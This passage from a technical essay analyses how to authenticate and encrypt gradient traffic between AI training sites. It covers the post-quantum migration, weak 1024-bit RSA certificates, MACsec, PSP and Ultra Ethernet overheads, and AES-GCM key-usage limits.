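AI has made the change more urgent. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not identify the algorithms, but said the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. The chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026), and the centre confirmed that it concerned algorithms in current use.

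On 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US agency that sets security rules for classified networks, advised the operators and vendors of those networks to speed up the change immediately. Its guidance lists algorithms to look for, including 256-bit elliptic curves, such as P-256 and Curve25519, but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) infers from this list that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought.

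Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the new list might look the same without any new attack. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, but Valsorda's reading is plausible enough for an operator to find out where its jobs depend on 256-bit curves:

| Mechanism | Public-key method |
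|---|---|
| MACsec with a secret entered by an administrator | none |
| PSP and Ultra Ethernet packet keys | none, but the channels that deliver them usually need one |
| IKEv2 | Diffie–Hellman, with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures |
| SPIRE certificates | P-256 by default |
| Intel TDX attestation | P-256 |
| AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA attestation | P-384 |

If P-256 turned out to be breakable, an attacker could forge Intel's evidence without opening a server. AES-GCM and packet-key derivation would be unaffected, but they would be protecting a connection to an impostor.

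Key agreement is the easier part to change. In a hybrid exchange, the two sides run ML-KEM alongside an elliptic-curve method and combine the results into one key, so an attacker has to break both. Valsorda, who notes that the NSA now accepts hybrids, recommends moving TLS connections to one called X25519MLKEM768. It adds about a kilobyte in each direction, which hardly matters when workers exchange hundreds of megabytes per bucket. IKEv2 has an extension that adds further key exchanges to the usual one.

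The reason to change the key exchange first is secrecy. An attacker can record the handshake and the encrypted traffic today, break the key exchange in a few years and read the gradients, but the job will have finished by then, so it will be too late to change them. To forge gradients, the attacker must break the key exchange while its keys are in use, or forge a signature and pose as a worker from the start.

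Post-quantum key agreement doesn't prevent this impersonation, so the certificates have to change too. Valsorda points out that authentication is secure only once the system accepts no vulnerable root of trust. A worker with a new ML-DSA certificate gains little if its peers would also accept a forged P-256 certificate in its name. Where ML-DSA isn't available yet, the NSA's guidance temporarily allows P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA. Keys built into attestation hardware may be harder to replace, because the chip maker has to support the change.

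Official deadlines are several years away. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a June 2026 US executive order requires the government's most important systems to change their key agreement by 2030 and their signatures by 2031. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027.

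### Old devices with 1024-bit RSA

Some older routers and server-management controllers have factory certificates with 1024-bit RSA keys. Operators who use these certificates for IKEv2 or for the login that precedes MACsec have a more immediate reason to replace them.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found ways to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and factor the keys with less work. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the forgery still takes about four billion queries. If each query is a request for a signature, a device that produces 1,000 signatures per second would take 46 days to answer them all. An operator could block this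 by limiting how often the device signs.

Factoring is harder to block because the attacker needs only the public key. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes how Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt factoring software for GPUs and factored an 896-bit number in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years. The standard formula for the method's running time suggests that 1,024 bits would take roughly 30 times as much work, or 900 GPU-years. That would occupy 10,000 GPUs for about a month, even without DeepMind's improvement. The estimate is rough and ignores differences in memory needs, but it suggests that an organisation that can train a large model could carry out the attack.

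An attacker on the route who has factored a gateway's key could impersonate that gateway in a new IKEv2 exchange, then read and change the traffic between the sites. Recorded traffic from earlier sessions would stay secret, because IKEv2 uses the RSA key only to sign and derives the traffic keys from Diffie–Hellman. To stop the attack, the gateway needs a new certificate, and the gateway at the other site has to stop accepting the old one and any root certificate with a 1024-bit key.

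## The cost at terabit rates

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and the training software stores each gradient value in 16 bits, so one complete gradient takes up 200 GB. Each of two sites sums its own workers' gradients and sends the total to the other over a connection that carries 1.6 terabits per second in each direction. Since 1.6 terabits is 200 GB, the exchange takes one second.

Authentication adds bytes to gradient traffic, requires cryptographic work at both ends, and requires the operator to change keys from time to time. How much this slows training depends mainly on which chip does the cryptographic work.

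### Extra bytes and delay

With 4,096 bytes of gradient in each packet, 200 GB fills about 48.8 million packets. Ultra Ethernet adds a 12-byte security header and a 16-byte tag to each one. These 28 bytes add about 0.7% to the gradient data, or 1.4 GB over the whole exchange, which takes another 7 milliseconds to send.

| Protection | Bytes added per packet | Share of gradient data | Added to 200 GB |
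|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra Ethernet | 28 | 0.7% | 1.4 GB |
| MACsec, on each link | 24 or 32 | 0.6% or 0.8% | 1.2 or 1.6 GB |
| PSP | 40 | 1.0% | 2.0 GB |
| IPsec tunnel (IPv4, AES-GCM) | about 55 | 1.3% | 2.7 GB |
| Training process, one tag per 512 KiB piece | 16 per piece | 0.003% | 6 MB |

An unprotected Ultra Ethernet packet has about 100 bytes of headers, and the security fields add roughly a quarter to that. The net increase can be slightly smaller because, as Hoefler and colleagues note, a card can omit the transport's 4-byte checksum when the packet has a tag.

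Acknowledgements need protection too. If the receiving card acknowledges every packet separately, the security fields on those acknowledgements add another 1.4 GB in the opposite direction. Ultra Ethernet lets a card acknowledge several packets at once, which avoids most of this.

The delay is also small over long distances. A receiver can't verify a packet until the tag at its end has arrived, which takes 41 nanoseconds for a 4,096-byte packet at 800 gigabits per second. With MACsec, every port on the route waits for the tag. Over the seven links of the earlier two-site example, the waits add up to about 0.3 microseconds, compared with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds on the 83-kilometre fibre.

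Hoefler and colleagues consider round trips of about 10 microseconds inside a site. Four MACsec links would add 0.16 microseconds each way, or about 3% of the round trip. They would add this delay only if the switches would otherwise start forwarding a frame before it had fully arrived. The delay matters more inside a server or rack, where designers aim for less than a microsecond.

### Engines in routers and network cards

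At 1.6 terabits per second, a 16-byte block arrives every 80 picoseconds. A circuit that runs at 1 gigahertz therefore has to process 12.5 blocks per clock cycle. AES with a 256-bit key takes 14 rounds per block, so the chip needs the equivalent of 175 round circuits working at once. This is feasible because counter mode encrypts each block independently. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* says AES-GCM is what enables MACsec and IPsec to reach terabit speeds.

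Rambus' *Multi-channel Ultra Ethernet TSS Transform Engine (UET-TSS-IP-69)* describes a ready-made engine for Ultra Ethernet's security sublayer that runs at up to 1.6 terabits per second, with separate paths for incoming and outgoing packets. The engine finds the domain key in on-chip memory, derives the packet key, updates the headers and encrypts the data. If Rambus' own speed rating holds, one such engine at each site could handle the whole exchange.

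Two 800-gigabit network cards could do the same job if both encrypted at full speed. Broadcom (2026) shows such a card, the Thor Ultra, and lists MACsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet's group keys as security options for networks between servers. At the edge of the site, the exchange would use one thirty-second of a 51.2-terabit router's capacity.

Dedicated engines still take up chip area and use power. Semiconductor Engineering cautions that even hardware-accelerated IPsec requires balancing throughput, latency and power efficiency. Hop-by-hop protection also repeats the work on every link. With MACsec on all seven links in the two-site example, the 14 ports process 2.8 TB of data to deliver 200 GB, while card-to-card authentication processes 400 GB. The extra processing doesn't slow the exchange if every port has a fast enough engine, but it adds to the operator's equipment and electricity costs.

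### Software on the processor

Processors are much slower at this work. Lee and colleagues measured about 1.82 GB per second for AES-GCM with OpenSSL on an Intel Xeon server, and they cite 4 GB per second from NVIDIA. They don't say how many cores either figure used, so the table treats each as the speed of one encryption program. The last row is an assumed speed for a well-tuned library on a recent core, which can process several AES blocks with one instruction.

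| Speed of one program | Programs to encrypt 200 GB in one second | Programs to encrypt and decrypt 200 GB each |
|---|---|---|
| 1.82 GB/s | 110 | 220 |
| 4 GB/s | 50 | 100 |
| 10 GB/s (assumed) | 20 | 40 |

If a single core can run each program at the stated speed, these are also the numbers of cores each site needs. That load is heavy for one gateway server but light for a whole site. If 1,000 servers share the exchange, each encrypts 0.2 GB and decrypts 0.2 GB. A program running at 4 GB/s does this in a tenth of a second. The training processes could therefore authenticate traffic between the sites with a modest amount of computation.

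Traffic inside a site is harder to encrypt in software. A server with eight 800-gigabit network cards can send 800 GB per second, and encrypting that would take 200 programs, each handling 4 GB per second. The data would also have to pass through the processor's memory, where the software reads and writes every byte.

Google's servers can send and receive data without copying it, but Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh explain that software encryption limited the benefit because the processor still had to read and write all the data. When Google used PSP to move encryption to the network cards and combined this with copy-free networking, throughput tripled for 1 MB messages.

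Before Google moved this work to its network cards, encrypting and decrypting messages between services took about 0.7% of its processing power and a corresponding amount of memory. As of 2022, PSP in the network cards was saving 0.5% of Google's total processing power. In a fleet of 100,000 identical servers, that would equal 500 servers. Some of the remaining load may come from older machines, for which Google wrote a software version of PSP.

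Both percentages are averages over Google's whole fleet, including programs that rarely use the network, so they don't measure the overhead encryption would add to a training job that fills its links at every iteration.

### Software on the accelerators

The largest published slowdowns come from accelerators that do the cryptography in software. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure confidential training across several accelerators, but NVIDIA had not released suitable drivers, so they emulated it. They wrote their own encryption and authentication kernels (programs that run on the accelerator) and added them to ordinary training runs.

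In a ring of n accelerators, each all-reduce takes 2(n−1) steps, and at every step an accelerator protects one chunk and checks another. For k all-reduces in an iteration, that makes

4k(n−1) operations.

Training ResNet-50, a small image-recognition model, requires five all-reduces per iteration, so each of four accelerators performs 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 operations. GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, requires 142 all-reduces, so each accelerator performs 1,704 operations.

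With protection on four accelerators, the six tested models took an average of 8.68 times as long per iteration as without it, and GPT-2-XL took 41.6 times as long. On eight accelerators, the average rose to about 16 times and GPT-2-XL reached 81.8 times.

Larger buckets helped a great deal because they reduced the number of all-reduces. The table shows the results for GPT-2-XL, taking the cryptographic cost of one transfer at the default setting as 1:

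| Bucket setting | Actual size | Transfers | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 MB | 145 | 1 | 145 |
| 100 MB | 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 200 MB | 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 400 MB | 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 800 MB | 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

At the 400 MB setting, protected training took 3.03 times as long as unprotected training on four accelerators and 1.62 times as long on two. The drawback of larger buckets is that the software waits longer before it can start sending, so it overlaps less communication with computation.

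Larger buckets clearly help, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because the published figures don't fully agree. Lee and colleagues also report that the 400 MB setting made the four-accelerator run 7.31 times faster, which would reduce a 41.6-fold slowdown to 5.7-fold, not 3.03-fold. Nine transfers of 430 MB also total only 3.9 GB, while the other rows of the table each total between 6 and 7 GB.

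### Why these slowdowns don't apply to hardware engines

The kernels in this experiment ran on the same accelerators as the training, and each one had a large overhead that hardly depended on the amount of data. A straight line through the 44 MB and 430 MB rows suggests that over 90% of the overhead of a default transfer was fixed. An engine that encrypts data as it passes through a port doesn't have to launch a kernel for every message.

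The fixed overhead per operation also explains why the slowdown grew so quickly with the number of accelerators. Going from two accelerators to four triples the number of operations per all-reduce, from 4 to 12, and the measured overhead tripled too. But each accelerator sends only 1.5 times as much data, because the chunks get smaller. An accelerator never sends more than twice the size of its gradient, however large the ring becomes, so the overhead would level off with an engine whose processing time depended on the number of bytes.

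The GPT-2 runs used a batch of one example per accelerator because of limited memory. There was therefore very little computation to set against each exchange. Suppose the accelerators did 16 times as much computation before exchanging gradients, with the same cryptographic cost. If an unprotected iteration originally takes 1 unit of time and the cryptography adds 40.6, the slowdown falls from 41.6 to

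(16 + 40.6) / 16 ≈ 3.5.

The overhead also depends on how the software divides the model. Protection added just 21% when Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on two accelerators with fully sharded data parallelism, in which each accelerator permanently stores only part of the model.

They checked the emulation against NVIDIA's real confidential mode on a single H100 accelerator, and running times differed by up to 16% for the image models and by an average of 1.3% for the language models. But a single accelerator doesn't exchange gradients with another, so this comparison didn't test the operations that caused the large slowdowns.

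The experiment is evidence against encrypting traffic in software kernels. Its results don't indicate the overhead on current hardware, because NVIDIA's Blackwell generation encrypts traffic between accelerators in dedicated hardware.

It also provides little evidence about links between sites, because all the traffic stayed between accelerators in one server and crossed no gateways, network cards or long-distance fibre. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the processors to become the bottleneck once a job spans several servers.

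### Computing one tag in parallel

Lee and colleagues call the AES-GCM tag calculation inherently serial, but this is true only of the usual procedure. Starting from Y₀ = 0, that procedure computes

Yᵢ = (Yᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Xᵢ)·H

for each block Xᵢ. For four blocks, the result is

X₁·H⁴ ⊕ X₂·H³ ⊕ X₃·H² ⊕ X₄·H.

Two processing units can compute H² in advance and share the work:

- **Unit 1:** (X₁·H² ⊕ X₃)·H² = X₁·H⁴ ⊕ X₃·H²
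- **Unit 2:** (X₂·H² ⊕ X₄)·H = X₂·H³ ⊕ X₄·H

Combining the two results with exclusive-or gives the same value. The receiver doesn't need to know how the sender divided the work, and dividing it doesn't lengthen or weaken the tag. A 400 MB bucket contains 25 million blocks, so 65,536 units would handle about 380 blocks each.

Lee and colleagues instead split the data into as many as 65,536 chains, numbered the chains so that an attacker couldn't reorder them, and computed them in parallel. Unlike the algebraic method, this changes the message format, so both ends have to support it.

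In their results, the parallel version's overhead per transfer rose by only 60% when the data grew almost tenfold, from 44 MB to 430 MB. The overhead would have risen almost tenfold too if a serial calculation had dominated it. It increased more sharply at 861 MB, when the chains outgrew the accelerator's capacity for parallel work. The limit is the number of processing units, and engines in routers and network cards have to compute the tag in parallel anyway to keep up with 12.5 blocks per clock cycle.

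### Signing and hashing

Signatures take far more computation than message authentication codes. If each site signed every packet, one exchange would need 48.8 million signatures in each direction, compared with 500 if each site signed every 400 MB bucket instead.

| Signature | Bytes | One per packet | One per bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curve | 64 | 3.1 GB | 32 KB |
| P-384 elliptic curve | 96 | 4.7 GB | 48 KB |
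| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 118 GB | 1.2 MB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 | 162 GB | 1.7 MB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 226 GB | 2.3 MB |

The last three rows are the versions of the post-quantum standard ML-DSA, from weakest to strongest. An ML-DSA-87 signature is larger than the 4,096 bytes of gradient in a packet, so signing every packet would more than double the traffic. Assuming a processor core can make 5,000 such signatures per second, signing every packet would also require nearly 10,000 cores. At that rate, one core could sign all 500 buckets in a tenth of a second.

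The 16-byte AES-GCM tag doesn't need to grow in this way, because the Ultra Ethernet Consortium (2025) considers AES-GCM with a 256-bit key consistent with the NSA's requirements for resistance to quantum computers.

The sender has to hash a whole bucket before signing it, and hashing usually takes more computation than signing. SHA-256, a common hash function, is serial because the calculation for each 64-byte block needs the result of the previous one. If one core hashes 2 GB per second, each site needs 100 cores to hash the 200 GB it sends within a second, and another 100 to check what it receives.

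One core would take 0.2 seconds to hash a 400 MB bucket. The workers can hash most buckets while others are in transit, but they can't use the last one until the receiver has checked it. This wait would make the one-second exchange about 20% longer.

A hash tree avoids this delay. The sender splits the bucket into 763 pieces of up to 512 KiB, hashes each one separately, then hashes the list of results and signs the final hash. With 100 cores sharing the pieces, hashing the last bucket takes about 2 milliseconds. Instead of signing each bucket's final hash, the sender could sign a single 16 KB list of all 500 bucket hashes. The receiver then couldn't verify any bucket's origin until the end of the exchange, but it usually has to wait for all the gradients before updating the model anyway.

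The sender can't avoid hashing the gradient by signing the AES-GCM tags instead. Anyone with the AES-GCM key can construct other data with the same tag, so the receiver could attach a genuine signature to a gradient the sender never produced.

### How long a key lasts

A card that sends 4,096-byte packets at 800 gigabits per second gets through about 24.4 million packets per second. At that rate, it would reach the limits of the main protocols after these times:

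| Limit | Packets | Time at 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra Ethernet, strictest key limit | 2²⁷ (134 million) | 5.5 seconds |
| Ultra Ethernet, packets in one protected connection | 2 billion | 1.4 minutes |
| MACsec, 32-bit packet number | 2³² (4.3 billion) | 2.9 minutes |
| A key limit of 2³⁴ packets | 17 billion | 12 minutes |
| Ultra Ethernet, loosest key limit | 2^34.5 (24 billion) | 17 minutes |
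| Ultra Ethernet, 48-bit packet counter | 2⁴⁸ | 133 days |
| MACsec, 64-bit packet number | 2⁶⁴ | 24,000 years |

At 1.6 terabits per second, all these times halve. Ports this fast are coming, since the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Release Notes* (2026) add support for 200 gigabits per second on each lane, and eight lanes make 1.6 terabits per second. The notes list no change to the key limits.

MACsec's 32-bit limit exists because its packet numbers form part of the nonce. Seaman warned in a 2011 proposal to the IEEE, *GCM-AES-XPN Cipher Suites for MACsec*, that a 400-gigabit link full of minimum-size frames could use up a key's packet numbers in a little over two seconds. The time works out to about seven seconds, but the concern was reasonable.

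MACsec's key agreement can replace keys that quickly, but it may stop for about 60 seconds while the operator upgrades a device's software. An 800-gigabit port sending 4 KB packets could normally keep sending through this pause if it had a fresh key. With 1 KB packets, even a fresh key's packet numbers would run out after about 45 seconds, and the port would have to stop sending.

Seaman proposed a 64-bit packet number that leaves the frame format unchanged, because the frame still carries only the lower 32 bits. The sender and receiver each track the upper 32 bits and increment them when the lower 32 wrap around. To make room in the 12-byte nonce, a 4-byte sender identifier replaces the usual 8-byte one, and both ends combine the nonce with a secret value that changes with each key. The IEEE later adopted extended packet numbers in MACsec.

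### The dispute over key limits

A longer counter prevents nonces from repeating, but it doesn't determine how much data one key should protect. While developing the standard, members of the Ultra Ethernet Consortium agreed on a limit between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets, depending on whether the security model assumes one user or many. A key can last 181 times as long under the upper limit as under the lower one.

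The reason for any such limit is that AES, under one key, never turns two different input blocks into the same output block. The key stream in counter mode therefore never repeats a block, while a truly random stream eventually would. An attacker who sees enough encrypted data has a small chance of telling the difference. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, a draft for internet standards, collect the relevant formulas. For one key, q packets and a total of s blocks, the attacker's advantage is at most

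(s + q + 1)² / 2¹²⁹.

A packet with 4,096 bytes contains 256 blocks, so the limit depends on how small the operator wants this probability to be:

| Permitted probability | Packets per key | Time at 800 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁶⁰ | 94 million | 3.9 seconds |
| 2⁻⁵⁰ | 3 billion | 2 minutes |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 97 billion | 66 minutes |

TLS uses the 2⁻⁶⁰ target. By this formula, the consortium's lower limit corresponds to a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁹ and its upper limit to about 2⁻⁴⁴, or 1 in 18 trillion. The standard doesn't show how the consortium arrived at the upper limit. That limit equals the number of blocks, not packets, that the formula allows at the TLS target, which may be a coincidence.

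Günther and colleagues say that operators must not use the single-key formula if they change keys or have several connections. An attacker who watches many keys needs to succeed against only one of them. For protocols that hide their nonces with a secret random value, as Ultra Ethernet does, they give a combined bound on the attacker's chance of breaking either secrecy or integrity:

(q + v) · L · B / 2¹²⁷.

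Here q is the total number of packets across all keys, v is the number of forgery attempts, L is the packet length in blocks, and B is the largest number of blocks under any one key.

A job with 1,000 cards, each sending at 800 gigabits per second for 30 days, sends about 6 × 10¹⁶ packets. If each sender has its own key and there are few forgery attempts, changing keys every 2²⁷ packets gives a bound of about 1 in 300 million for the entire month. With 2^34.5 packets per key, the bound is about 1 in 1.7 million. To meet the TLS target of 2⁻⁶⁰ for the whole job, each key could protect only about nine blocks, less than one packet. Operators therefore can't meet that target just by changing keys more often. They have to accept a higher probability or use another cipher.

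An attacker succeeds in this sense by telling encrypted data from random data, even without getting the key or a readable gradient. If the operator cares only about tampering, the single-key formula for integrity gives a far looser limit of about 2⁵⁹ forgery attempts at a target of 2⁻⁶⁰. An attacker sending only forgeries at 800 gigabits per second would need about 750 years to make that many, and an Ultra Ethernet card would stop accepting packets in the domain long before then.

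A limit of a few seconds therefore seems unnecessarily strict for an operator who needs only integrity. However, Günther and colleagues recommend the combined bound by default and note that AES-GCM with many keys has no separate integrity bound.

In Ultra Ethernet's cluster mode, operators can follow the strict limit with little overhead because the key can change automatically as the packet counter rises. In the standard's example, the key changes about every 2³² packets, or three minutes at 800 gigabits per second. An operator could include five more bits of the counter in the key derivation to change the key every 5.5 seconds, without sending any messages.

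Direct mode has no automatic key change, so the management service has to give every card a new key. A card should warn the service as it approaches the limit, and once it reaches the limit it has to drop its packets. If an operator used the strict limit and set the warning at half of it, the service would have less than three seconds to update the whole domain before the job stopped.

The problem is worse in direct mode, because all cards encrypt with the same key but each counts only its own packets. If 1,000 cards send at full speed, together they reach the limit of 2²⁷ packets in 5.5 milliseconds. To enforce that limit, the operator would have to divide it by the number of cards, and no management service could realistically replace keys fast enough. Direct mode is therefore practical for a large job only with a much looser limit. Cluster mode avoids the problem by giving each sender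 its own packet key.
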